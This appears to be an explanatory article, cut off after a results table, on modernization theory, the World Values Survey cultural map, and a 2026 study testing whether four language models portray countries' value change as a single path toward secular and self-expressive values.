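# Do language models learn a one-way path of cultural modernization from their training text?

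## The values map and how language models acquire a picture of cultures

Modernization theory is the claim, in sociology and political science, that economic development changes people's beliefs and values in a broadly predictable direction. Its best-known current version draws on the World Values Survey (WVS), which researchers have repeated in waves since 1981, and on a two-dimensional map of the world's cultures that they compute from the survey. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also represent national values. A user can ask how Egyptians or Swedes would answer a survey question and get a detailed estimate. Researchers have checked such estimates against single waves of the survey for some years, but the question of whether models also represent how a society's values change is newer. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) compared models with two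 decades of survey waves in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, and knew of no earlier study that had asked this question. A related suspicion is that models treat all cultural change as one journey from tradition to modernity.

### Classical and revised modernization theory

Karl Marx claimed that less developed societies would come to resemble economically developed ones. Later theorists, including the sociologist Daniel Bell, agreed that development transforms culture, and many expected religion to fade. Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker recount this history in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000). They add that well into the twentieth century, modernization was commonly seen as uniquely Western, and as possible for other peoples only if they abandoned their own traditions. Opposing thinkers, from Max Weber to Samuel Huntington, saw cultural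 values as a lasting and independent influence on society. Inglehart and Baker tested both views on survey data from 65 societies and found evidence for both. Economic development was associated with a shift away from absolute norms and towards tolerance, trust and participation, but a society's Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past continued to influence its values even as it developed.

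Inglehart, who founded the WVS, and the political scientist Christian Welzel built a revised modernization theory on that double result. Their book *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005) describes two phases. As workers leave farms for factories, societies tend to exchange traditional values for secular-rational ones, and religion and inherited authority lose influence. As workers later leave factories for services and knowledge work, societies move from survival values to self-expression values, and people give less priority to economic and physical security and more to autonomy and having a say.

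Existential security, the sense that one's survival is not in doubt, drives both phases. People who grew up with that sense put goals other than survival first, and jobs in a knowledge economy accustom them to using their own judgement. Since the conditions of youth matter most, a society changes largely as younger generations replace older ones. Inglehart (2018), in *Evolutionary Modernization and Cultural Change*, therefore expects long delays between growing security and a visible shift in a society's prevailing values. Consistent with this, surveys find that the young are far more secular and self-expressive than the old in rich postindustrial countries, while the generations hardly differ in poor countries without sustained growth. People born in the same years also don't become more traditional as they age, which counts against the simpler explanation that generations differ because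 everyone grows conservative with time.

Inglehart and Welzel qualify this account in *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010). They write that modernization is not linear, because industrial and postindustrial development push values in different directions. It is probabilistic, because leaders and national events also affect it. Economic collapse can reverse it, as happened in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain during the Great Depression and in most Soviet successor states in the 1990s. They also deny that modernization means Westernization, citing East Asia's growth rates.

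In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) tried to statistically separate the effects of economics and cultural heritage on countries' values. On the traditional versus secular-rational axis, economic variables alone explained 33 percent of the differences between countries, cultural heritage alone explained 56 percent, and the two together explained 76 percent. On the survival versus self-expression axis, economics alone explained 76 percent, heritage alone 53 percent, and the two together 79 percent. The shares overlap because the Protestant and English-speaking countries are also rich, so the two effects can't be fully separated. Some effects of history are still clear. Decades of communist rule left societies both more secular and more survival-minded than their income would predict, and English-speaking countries, especially the United States, are more traditional than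 their wealth would suggest.

Inglehart and Welzel expect rich, secure societies to drift gradually towards the secular and self-expressive corner of the map. Of low-income societies they write only that these "will not necessarily show any movement". Their revised theory is often confused with the cruder one-path assumption, which is that all societies move in the same direction on both axes, at different speeds and without turning back. A language model that pushed every country towards the secular and self-expressive corner would be reproducing the one-path assumption, so its errors would not be evidence against the revised theory, which has its own critics.

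### From ten questions to a position on the map

In each wave of the World Values Survey (WVS), interviewers put a shared questionnaire to samples of national populations. More than 450,000 people in 120 countries have taken part since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and was planned to end in 2026.

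The map condenses a questionnaire of several hundred items into two axes. When Inglehart ran a factor analysis (a technique for finding which answers rise and fall together) on 43 societies surveyed around 1990, two dimensions accounted for more than half of the differences between countries. The same two dimensions appeared again after the next wave added 23 countries. Ten questions, five for each axis, are enough to reproduce them. *Inglehart's values*, a one-page list, sorts the questions by axis. *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the survey's variables, gives the answer codes and shows how strongly each question correlates with its axis across 65 societies.

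Two of the ten items are indices built from several choices. For the autonomy index, respondents choose up to five qualities from a list of those that children might learn at home. Independence and determination each add a point, and obedience and religious faith each subtract one. For the postmaterialism index, respondents choose the two most important goals for the nation out of four. Order and stable prices are the materialist goals, and free speech and a greater say in government are the postmaterialist ones. A respondent scores 1 for two materialist choices, 2 for one of each and 3 for two postmaterialist choices.

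The table shows how the answers of an invented respondent, a 45-year-old nurse, are turned into scores. God is very important to her and she would welcome more respect for authority, but she wants children to learn independence and determination as well as faith. She is very happy, is wary of strangers, and has signed petitions. The averages and standard deviations in the table are also invented, and stand in for those of all the survey's respondents.

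| Axis | Question and answer codes | Correlation with axis | Her answer | Average (standard deviation) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional vs secular-rational | Importance of God, 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) | 0.91 | 10 | 7.6 (3.0) | −0.8 |
| | Autonomy index, −2 to 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 (1.25) | +0.8 |
| | Abortion, 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | 0.78 | 2 | 3.5 (2.5) | −0.6 |
| | National pride, 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all) | 0.78 | 2 | 1.6 (0.8) | +0.5 |
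| | More respect for authority, 1 (good) to 3 (bad) | 0.72 | 1 | 1.35 (0.7) | −0.5 |
| Survival vs self-expression | Postmaterialism index, 1 to 3 | 0.86 | 2 | 1.7 (0.6) | +0.5 |
| | Happiness, 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all) | 0.81 | 1 | 1.9 (0.75) | +1.2 |
| | Homosexuality, 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | 0.78 | 5 | 3.8 (3.0) | +0.4 |
| | Signing a petition, 1 (have done) to 3 (never would) | 0.77 | 1 | 2.2 (0.8) | +1.5 |
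| | Trust, 1 (most people) to 2 (can't be too careful) | 0.56 | 2 | 1.8 (0.4) | −0.5 |

Each score is her answer minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The sign is reversed for questions where a high code marks the traditional or survival end. For example, her answer on the importance of God is 0.8 standard deviations above the average, so her score is −0.8. Her five scores on the traditional versus secular-rational axis average −0.12, and those on the survival versus self-expression axis average +0.62. The map runs from traditional at the bottom to secular-rational at the top, and from survival on the left to self-expression on the right, so she is to the right of the centre and slightly below it.

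Individual respondents can fall anywhere on the map, and a country's position is the weighted mean of theirs, with weights that correct for groups the sample over- or under-represents. Countries' relative positions change slowly, and Inglehart and Welzel report correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 between countries' scores in one wave and the next. This makes it hard to test whether a language model has learned how cultures change, because a model with good information about only one wave would rank countries well in every other wave too.

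The steps in the example (standardize, orient, average) are a simplified version of the method used by Daryani and colleagues, who score the four child qualities separately, so that one question supplies four of the eight components on the traditional versus secular-rational axis. The usual published map is calculated differently, as Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) describe in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*. The analyst runs a principal component analysis on the standardized individual answers to find the weighted combinations of questions that capture the most variation, then applies a varimax rotation, which turns the axes until each question weighs mainly on one of them. Rescaling gives final coordinates of 1.81 times the survival versus self-expression component plus 0.38, and 1.61 times the traditional versus secular-rational component minus 0.01. The two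 components capture 39 percent of the variation between individuals, so the map omits most of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's. The two methods put coordinates on different scales, so distances measured with one can't be compared directly with distances measured with the other. Welzel also constructed a related index, emancipative values, which measures how far people favour individual freedom over obedience to the group.

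### What a model takes from its text

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers adjust these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting each next word in a pretraining corpus, a body of text from web pages, books, articles and code that can reach trillions of words. Nobody labels the sentences as true, outdated or partisan. The model picks up information about cultures because it improves prediction. Information about Polish churchgoing, for example, helps the model continue a sentence about Sunday mornings in a Polish village.

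Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example answers, on human ratings of its replies or against written principles. This stage shapes the tone of the model's answers and the values they express when a user has not specified whose point of view to take.

As a language model turns a prompt into an answer, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these and look for a direction that separates, for example, descriptions of religious societies from descriptions of secular ones. They can also add such a direction to the activations while the model runs, which changes its output. This technique is called activation steering.

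The easier way to study a model is to ask it questions, but what its answers show depends on the wording of the prompt. Daryani and colleagues used three versions of each survey question. One asked about "a population of adults" with no country, one named a country, and one named both a country and the year of a survey. The last two are country-conditioned prompts, which elicit the model's picture of a particular society. The model had to state what share of the population would choose each option. If it put 50 percent of a country at "very proud", 35 at "quite proud", 10 at "not very proud" and 5 at "not at all proud", its estimate of the national average would be 1.7 on the four-point scale. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the nurse.

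When a prompt names no country, the model gives its default answers. Greco and colleagues put the map's questions to gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without assigning it a persona, and its answers fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the map. A model's default doesn't determine how accurately it can describe a particular country, such as Pakistan.

Text about cultures contains facts about particular places and dates, from sources such as polls, news reports and memoirs. It also contains stories about where cultures are heading, and both can appear in one paragraph. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), a news release for a new edition of the map, reports that countries have kept remarkably stable positions relative to one another. It then says that populations move from the lower left of the map to the upper right as they grow richer and better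 educated, and concludes that humanity is in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression". It omits the reversals that Inglehart and Welzel describe elsewhere. A model trained on many such passages could learn the facts, the story, or a blend in which it relies on the story where facts are scarce, as they are likely to be for a small country in a year that few people wrote about.

A model might also arrive at the one-path assumption without reading any such story. Its training text shows that richer countries tend to be more secular and more self-expressive. Given a prompt about a country at a time when it was poorer, the model could infer from this pattern that the country's values were more traditional then, whether or not they were. Post-training could also push the model toward the assumption if the people who rate answers prefer accounts of progress. All of these causes would produce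 similar answers, so a finding that models move countries along one path would not show which cause was responsible.

### Who depends on the answer

The question is whether language models represent cultural change as a single path towards secular and self-expressive values, and whether they learned this from their training text. The answer has practical consequences for two groups of people.

A developer might steer an assistant to give more weight to personal autonomy, intending to move it only along the survival versus self-expression axis. If the model has learned the two axes as a single direction, the same adjustment may also make its answers less religious and less deferential to authority. Users in Lagos or Manila may notice this before the developer does. The problem is worse for anyone who wants one system to serve societies whose values are moving in different directions.

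Others use language models as cheap substitutes for human respondents, an approach social scientists have proposed under the name "silicon samples". Daryani and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already get information through these systems every day. An analyst who asks a model about public opinion in a post-Soviet republic in the 1990s needs it to reproduce the retreat towards survival values that surveys recorded there. A model that has learned a pattern of steady progress would instead describe a plausible liberalization. The error would be hardest to catch in countries and years without a survey, where researchers are most tempted to use a substitute.

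## What the claim predicts and what surveys record

The suspicion that language models treat cultural change as a single path combines six claims, and evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others. For example, a model could push every society towards the secular and self-expressive corner of the map without rating that corner as better. For each claim, the table gives an observation that would support it, one that would refute it, and the main rival explanation.

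| Claim | Supporting observation | Refuting observation | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models move societies towards the secular and self-expression poles as the date advances | Later dates produce more secular and self-expressive answers even for countries whose surveyed values stayed put | Models leave such countries roughly where they were | Most surveyed countries did drift that way, and the model tracks the drift |
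| They do so for every society alike | The model's paths for different countries resemble one another more than the surveyed paths do | Differences between the model's paths match differences between the surveyed ones | The countries in the test really did change in similar ways |
| They do not turn back | The model keeps a country moving forward through a surveyed reversal | The model turns at the right time and moves about as far | The surveyed turn is sampling error, and the model is right to ignore it |
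| They treat the two axes as one line | A shift on one axis brings a larger shift on the other than surveys would predict | The model moves a country on one axis alone where surveys show such a move | The two axes do move together in many societies |
| They treat the later state as better | The model prefers whichever description of a society carries the later date, even when researchers swap the dates | Swapping the dates makes no difference | The model favours tolerance, say, whenever it occurs |
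| The pretraining corpus is the cause | The pattern is present before post-training, and different training text changes it | The pattern appears only after post-training | Human raters rewarded answers that describe progress |

For the claims about movement, the rival explanation is usually that the change happened and the model describes it correctly. This is a serious possibility, because Daryani and colleagues report that nearly all of the 40 countries they studied moved towards the secular and self-expression poles between about 1999 and 2023. If a model moves every country 0.2 units in that direction, it will look fairly accurate for a country that really moved 0.3 units, and the error will be clear only for countries that stood still or moved back. A fair test therefore needs a good record of which countries those were. Surveys can supply that record, but they can't show whether a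 model rates later values as better, or where it learned to do so.

### Forty years of divergence

Daryani and colleagues rely on Jackson and Medvedev (2024) for the claim that the world's values have been moving apart. Jackson and Medvedev analysed answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in at least two waves of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They used the 40 value questions asked in all seven waves, a much wider set than the ten used for the map. They calculated each country's average answer to each question, then measured how widely the averages were spread at each point in time. If the world were converging on one set of values, the spread would shrink.

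The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for seven of them: whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and whether children should learn obedience. Between the first and last points in time, the spread grew by 141 percent for homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for obedience. Views diverged faster on questions closely tied to emancipative values, while ties to secular values made no significant difference. On the seven most divergent questions, average support for the emancipative answer rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas and stayed flat in Asia and Africa.

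Averages for whole continents hide two kinds of divergence between countries: they can move in opposite directions, or in the same direction at different rates. Australia and Pakistan show both. Between their first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality for children fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. Australians had favoured obedience more by 7 percentage points, and Pakistanis came to favour it more by 31. On divorce, both countries became more accepting, but Australia changed more. On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), Australia's average rose from 0.45 to 0.74 and Pakistan's from 0.10 to 0.15, so the gap widened from 0.35 to 0.59.

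The one-path assumption allows societies to move at different speeds, so it can explain the widening gap on divorce, and divergence alone does not refute it. It can't explain why Pakistanis came to value obedience more. The assumption fails when countries move in opposite directions, which Jackson and Medvedev found on some questions. On others, one group of countries moved and the rest stayed where they were.

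Their results also fit poorly with the idea that wealth brings the same values everywhere. Hong Kong and Canada both had a GDP per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 by 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Over roughly the same period, the share of people who wanted children to learn responsibility rose from 19 to 52 percent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 percent in Canada. Across all the countries, rich ones still tend to have similar values. But geographical closeness now predicts similar values better than it used to, which suggests that values have become more alike within regions and less alike between them.

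Few countries took part in the early waves, so part of the growth in spread could come from the survey reaching a more varied set of countries. Jackson and Medvedev checked this with 33 countries that supplied data in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries' values were further from the global median in both later decades than in the 1990s, so the changing sample does not fully explain the divergence. However, the divergence seems to have slowed. The same 33 countries showed no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s, and the spread on the seven most divergent questions levelled off in the later waves. A model that projected the divergence of the 1990s forward to the present would be extrapolating, as would one that projected steady convergence.

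### Evidence for a general trend

Other research gives more support to a common direction. Santos and others (2017), cited by Daryani and colleagues, found that individualism had risen in nearly every society they studied, though at very different speeds. This is compatible with Jackson and Medvedev's results, because countries moving in the same direction still grow apart if those in front move fastest.

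Surveys only go back a few decades, so researchers who want a longer record have to use other evidence. For *Literary Fiction Indicates Early Modernization in China Prior to Western Influence*, Zhong, Thouzeau and Baumard (2025) assembled 3,496 works of Chinese fiction from the Tang dynasty to 2022 and counted the words in their summaries that were associated with nine values. They classed love, friendship, open-mindedness, self-development and reciprocal cooperation as modern values, and honour, decency, intensive kinship and "tightness" (strict social norms) as traditional ones.

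Love, friendship, open-mindedness and cooperation became more prominent in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when China's economy was growing. The first Chinese translations of Western novels appeared at the end of the nineteenth century, so Western fiction can't account for this early rise. The modern values then became less prominent during the economic decline of the nineteenth century and recovered in the twentieth. Love, friendship and self-development declined again between the 1950s and the 1970s, the decades of the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution.

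Zhong and colleagues also compared old stories with later adaptations of them. In a Tang short story, for example, the heroine Yingying at first rejects a scholar's advances, and the affair ends unhappily. A later play based on it makes her passionate and gives the couple a happy ending. Across 630 such pairs, adaptations from more prosperous times contained more words for open-mindedness, friendship and self-development than the originals. Words for love showed no significant difference.

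Zhong and colleagues sorted the values into modern and traditional according to whether the associated words became more or less common between 1978 and 2022, so the recent rise of "modern" values is partly a result of the definition. The earlier rise and fall is stronger evidence because it played no part in the sorting. Present-day scholars and encyclopedia contributors also wrote most of the summaries, and they may differ from a story's first readers about what matters in it.

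If the result holds, it supports modernization theory's link between prosperity and modern values but contradicts the one-path assumption. In a society that had little contact with the West, a group of modern values rose with prosperity, then declined for more than a century. These values did not rise together everywhere, either. In modern fiction from Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore, love and open-mindedness rose with income, while friendship and cooperation declined.

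### Reversals and their causes

Post-Soviet countries moved back towards survival values in the 1990s, and several also moved back towards traditional values. This retreat fits revised modernization theory because it followed an economic collapse. If lost security were the only cause of reversals, a model could predict most of them correctly from a country's economy.

*Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) compares the first and latest surveys of 46 European and former Soviet countries between 1990 and 2014, scoring each country's emancipative values from 0 to 100. The scores rose in every European Union country except Finland and Greece. They fell in Turkey and in every member of the Eurasian Economic Union (Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan). Economic decline does not explain this fall, since economic output per person more than quadrupled in both Russia and Turkey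 between 1990 and 2011.

The countries' positions at the end of the Cold War alone gave little reason to expect this split. Support for emancipative values was then about equally weak in Russia and Belgium, stronger in Belarus than in France or Italy, and weaker in Poland than in Turkey. Akaliyski and Welzel attribute the later split to identity. As emancipative values came to be seen as Western, governments that defined their countries against the West encouraged people to reject them, while countries that wanted to join the European Union embraced them.

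This explanation is plausible, but the data can't fully establish it. Akaliyski and Welzel grouped countries by the alliances they belonged to in 2019, after most of the change had happened. Countries whose people were already becoming more liberal may have been more likely to join the European Union. Comparing the first and last surveys also can't show when a country changed direction or whether it did so more than once.

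Reversals also occur outside the former Soviet bloc. Daryani and colleagues identified them in six of their 40 countries, including Japan, India and Zimbabwe. They also cite Norris and Inglehart (2019) on rich democracies, where rising self-expression values provoked a traditionalist backlash among generations that the change had left behind. Such a backlash may alter elections without reversing the trend in a country's average, because the rest of the population can keep moving in the original direction. A model can therefore describe both a growing conservative movement and steadily liberalizing national averages without contradicting itself.

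Whether a country counts as having reversed can also depend on the questions and the years. Dahlum and Knutsen, in *Democracy by demand?*, list Russia among the countries where self-expression values rose between the early 1990s and the early 2000s. Akaliyski and Welzel found that Russia's emancipative values fell between its first and latest surveys. Daryani and colleagues, who used the ten map questions and started from about 1999, found little change. These results can all be correct because the measures and periods differ, but a researcher who tested a model on one measure and checked it against another could easily mistake the difference for a model error.

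### Whether the axes form one line

The former communist countries are secular but survival-minded, which shows that a country can be high on one of the map's axes and low on the other. Korotayev, Zinkina and colleagues (2019), in *Human Values and Modernization*, found a similar problem with a different set of values. They used two axes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, one of which runs from conservation to openness to change. The other runs from self-transcendence, or concern for others, to self-enhancement, which includes the pursuit of power and achievement.

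Korotayev and colleagues found that openness to change correlated negatively with self-enhancement in European countries (−0.56) but positively in Asia and Africa (+0.65). Across all the countries combined, the correlation was close to zero. Someone who learned how these values relate from European data would therefore make the wrong prediction for much of the world. After further analysis, the researchers thought lasting differences between civilizations were a more likely explanation than poorer countries being at an earlier stage of the same process.

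Schwartz's axes are related to those of the cultural map but not identical to them. Openness to change correlates with secular-rational values at 0.38, and self-transcendence correlates with self-expression values at 0.64. The study also compares countries with one another rather than following them over time. It gives a reason to check the relation between the map's axes region by region, and to avoid treating every link between them in a language model as a mistake. Jackson and Medvedev found that the main dimension along which countries differ on their 40 questions was strongly related to emancipative values and more weakly related to secular ones, so the human data show some connection between the two.

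### Whether answers are comparable across countries

All of these comparisons assume that a question measures the same thing in different countries, which survey researchers call measurement invariance. They usually test it by checking whether answers to a group of questions are related in the same way in every country. If people in Sweden who accept divorce also tend to accept abortion, but this isn't true in Jordan, an average of the two answers may not measure a single attitude in both countries.

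Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, ran such tests on Welzel's index across ten cultural zones. The index combines twelve questions in four groups, on personal autonomy, gender equality, people's voice in politics, and sexual and reproductive choice. In every zone, at least one question was only weakly related to the rest of its group, or was related in the opposite direction. Sokolov concluded that researchers should not use the full index to compare countries. Alemán and Woods (2016) had similarly concluded that several of the survey's value measures, including the map's two axes, were for the most part comparable only among a small number of Western postindustrial societies.

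The part of the index covering homosexuality, abortion and divorce passed Sokolov's test, which was less strict than the usual one. Answers to these three questions were related to one another in similar enough ways to allow comparisons across all the countries in the survey. The three are also among the seven questions on which Jackson and Medvedev found the most divergence, so that finding is less exposed to the criticism than comparisons based on the full index.

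Sokolov recounts that Welzel and Inglehart had already objected to tests of this kind. They wrote that the index describes societies, not individual personalities, and that individual errors largely cancel out when researchers average thousands of answers. They also denied that answers to the questions had to be closely related within each country. In their view, the index combines its parts much as a cost-of-living index combines the prices of bread and fuel, which need not rise and fall together. They cared instead that a country's score was strongly related to other things, such as its level of democracy.

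Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, added a mathematical argument. When nearly everyone in a country chooses the same end of an answer scale, the answers vary little. If 97 percent of a country's respondents say that homosexuality is never justifiable, their answers to that question can't be strongly related to their answers about divorce, however well they understand both. The usual tests may then indicate a difference in meaning where there is only a large difference in opinion.

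Meuleman and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that outside correlations are not proof, because correlating countries' scores with democracy already assumes that the scores are comparable. Fischer and colleagues, in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agreed that researchers can misuse the standard tests, but used simulations and data on the same questions about sexual and reproductive choice to show that a measure can have all the expected correlations and still be biased. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answered in *Against the mainstream* that they had proved mathematically that large differences between countries' averages make such scales fail invariance tests, so a failed test does not settle whether people understood the questions differently.

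Neither a failed test nor a strong correlation with democracy settles whether the answers are comparable. Researchers can still check some of a language model's predictions without resolving this dispute. If a model predicts how Jordanians answered a question about divorce, researchers can compare the prediction with Jordanians' actual answers without assuming that the question means the same thing in Sweden. That assumption matters when they combine several questions into a position on the map and compare distances between countries.

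### Whether values change politics or politics changes values

Inglehart and Welzel also claim that self-expression values help to produce democracy, because people who prize their own autonomy demand institutions that respect it. In their account, economic development changes values, and values change politics. If politics also changes values, a country's path will depend on coups, wars and treaties that its income doesn't predict, and a model that has learned a simple story of development will fail to predict many of the changes in that path.

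Dahlum and Knutsen tested the claim by asking whether countries became more democratic after their values changed. Countries where people hold stronger self-expression values are clearly more democratic. But countries where these values rose most between the early 1990s and the early 2000s did not tend to become more democratic, and the correlation between the two changes was slightly negative (−0.25). South Africa, Taiwan and Slovakia became considerably more democratic without a matching change in values.

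They then repeated one of Inglehart and Welzel's own analyses and found the same strong relationship. It shrank by 37 percent when they accounted for more differences between countries, such as religion and schooling. When they also replaced Inglehart and Welzel's measure of democracy, which includes control of corruption, with a more common one from Freedom House, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Finally, they filled in the years without surveys with statistical estimates so they could compare each country with itself over time. They found no evidence that self-expression values led to democracy or helped it survive, but they did find signs that living under democracy strengthened those values.

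West Germany illustrates the reverse sequence. The Allied powers imposed democracy there after the Second World War. In 1959–60, only 19 percent of West Germans thought that most people could be trusted, compared with 49 percent of Britons and 55 percent of Americans. By 2013 the figure for Germany was 45 percent. Trust is one of the five questions on the survival versus self-expression axis, and most of the increase came after democracy. But Germany also grew much richer over those decades, so this example alone can't separate the effect of democracy from that of prosperity.

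Inglehart and Welzel tested whether values predicted later democracy after accounting for earlier democracy, and concluded that the influence ran mainly from values to democracy. Dahlum and Knutsen object that the tests of democracy's influence on values covered only 19 countries, most of them long-standing democracies where democratic institutions might already have had their full effect on values.

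Welzel, Inglehart and Kruse disputed Dahlum and Knutsen's conclusions, and the theory contains a possible answer to them. It describes pressure that builds up under an authoritarian government until it becomes too hard to suppress. Self-expression values could then rise for decades without visibly affecting politics, and a comparison of changes over a few years would miss the connection. Dahlum and Knutsen respond that governments can hold out for a very long time by repressing opponents, buying them off or preventing them from organizing. They point to Iran, which scores fairly high on self-expression values and has cut off internet and phone access during unrest.

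Evidence from change over time counts against a strong effect of values on democracy, but it rests on less survey data than the number of observations suggests. Dahlum and Knutsen had five waves of surveys, and many countries had taken part in only some of them. Their procedure accurately estimated known results that they had hidden from it, but it could not recover a short-lived change that no survey recorded. The same shortage of surveys affects any test of a language model. Most of the 40 countries in Daryani and colleagues' study have only three usable waves, so a reversal could show up only at the second.

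## Testing whether models move countries along one path

Much of the evidence about language models and the values map concerns the answers a model gives when the prompt names no country or group to speak for. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put the map's ten questions to five GPT models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024, and told each to answer as "an average human being". All five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. On the scale of the published map, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but they differed on the traditional versus secular-rational axis, and newer models were not consistently more secular than older ones.

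A model's default answers give a single position with no date, so they can't show whether the model represents every country as becoming more like Finland. Testing that requires positions from at least two points in time. Two models could both answer like Finns by default, but when asked about Pakistan, where surveys found growing support for teaching children obedience, one might reproduce that growth while the other described a decline.

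A model's default answers don't show how well it can describe a country, even the one they most resemble. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a person born and living in Finland, the distance between its answers and Finland's surveyed position grew from 0.20 to 2.43. A similar prompt for Jordan cut the distance from 4.10 to 0.36. Naming a country made all five models more accurate on average, but in 19 to 29 percent of countries, depending on the model, it left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. To learn how a model represents change, researchers have to ask it to describe the same country at several dates.

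### Forty countries and four models

In September 2026, Daryani and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash move countries along one path. They distinguish snapshot alignment, which is how close a model places a society to its most recent surveyed position, from change alignment, which is how well the model reproduces the direction, rate, timing and reversals of the society's surveyed change. The test covered 40 countries and used survey waves from about 1999 to 2023. Each country needed at least three surveys in that period, including one in the latest wave. Fourteen had four surveys and 26 had three.

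Of the three kinds of prompt, the one without a country supplied a baseline. The prompt with a country but no year showed how a model portrays that country by default, and Daryani and colleagues used it to measure snapshot alignment. To measure change, they named both the country and the year of the fieldwork for each of 134 national surveys. For example, they described adults living in Argentina in 2017, gave the survey's question on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and asked the model to assign a probability to each of the ten points on the answer scale.

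Researchers call such an answer a verbalized distribution because it gives the whole spread of opinion at once. Nicole Meister and colleagues had earlier found this method more accurate than collecting many single answers or reading off the model's probabilities for each option. Collecting single answers is also flawed because a model's replies may vary for reasons unrelated to disagreement among Argentines. Daryani and colleagues collected ten verbalized distributions for each question and averaged them.

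They then sorted the countries by the shape of their surveyed paths. A country counted as stable if its total movement was less than 0.13 units per decade. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. For the other countries, they calculated how straight the path was, and repeated the calculation 2,000 times on random resamples of the respondents to see how much the result depended on who happened to be in the survey. This produced four groups:

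- Ten directional countries with clearly straight paths: Germany, the Netherlands, Romania, Serbia, Turkey, Kyrgyzstan, Thailand, Taiwan, Canada and Brazil.
- Six reversing countries: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe.
- Four stable countries: Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus.
- Twenty ambiguous countries, including the United States, China, Egypt and Nigeria, whose paths the surveys could not clearly classify as straight or bent.

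Daryani and colleagues at first counted seven reversing countries. They checked each reversal against a second path, computed from Welzel's indices of secular and emancipative values, and dropped Vietnam because its second path was almost perfectly straight. The other six passed. The stable group is less secure because it depends heavily on the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.10 would leave only Colombia and the Philippines in the group, while a cutoff of 0.16 would add eight countries to the original four, including Japan, which would then no longer count as a reversal.

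### Measures for comparing two paths

A country's path is a series of positions on the map, and the movement from one survey to the next is a step. To compare the directions of two steps, a and b, Daryani and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between them: cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b). The cosine is 1 when the steps point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

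Suppose a country first takes a step of (0.10, 0.20), or 0.10 units towards secular-rational values and 0.20 towards self-expression, and then a step of (−0.05, −0.10) in the opposite direction. A model's answers about the same three years give two steps of (0.05, 0.05).

| Measure | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Net displacement | Straight-line distance from first to last position | Country 0.11, model 0.14 |
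| Path length | Sum of the lengths of the steps | Country 0.34, model 0.14 |
| Straightness | Net displacement divided by path length | Country 0.33, model 1.00 |
| Turn angle | Angle between one step and the next | Country 180°, model 0° |
| Net direction | Cosine between the two start-to-end movements | 0.95 |
| Rate ratio | Model's net displacement divided by the country's | 1.26 |
| Stepwise cosine | Cosine for each pair of matching steps, averaged | 0 |
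| Timing signal | Stepwise cosine minus its average when the model's steps are in random order | 0 |

The net directions agree closely, at 0.95, because both paths end somewhat more secular and self-expressive than they began. The stepwise cosine averages 0, because the model's first step matches the country's at 0.95 but its second points nearly the opposite way, at −0.95. The model therefore matches the country's overall direction but misses its reversal in the second step. Shuffling the model's steps changes nothing because they are identical.

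The rate ratio of 1.26 is misleading here because the country turned back, which left its net displacement small. The model appears to have moved too far, but it travelled less than half the total distance that the country did. Daryani and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the ten directional countries when they judge rates.

A second model might take steps of (0.04, 0.08) and then (−0.02, −0.04). Its rate ratio would be only 0.4, but its stepwise cosine would be 1, and swapping its steps would change the cosine to −1. This model would move the country in the right direction at each step, but not far enough. A study that reported only how far models move countries would rank it below the first model.

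### Accurate positions with an uncertain date

The table gives the main results for each model.

| Result | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from latest surveyed position | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.238 |
| Average lag behind latest survey, in years | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Net direction within 90° of the surveyed one | 83% | 92% | 86% | 86% |
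| Median rate ratio, 10 directional countries | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Median movement of 4 stable countries (surveyed: 0.097) | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.170 | 0.145 |
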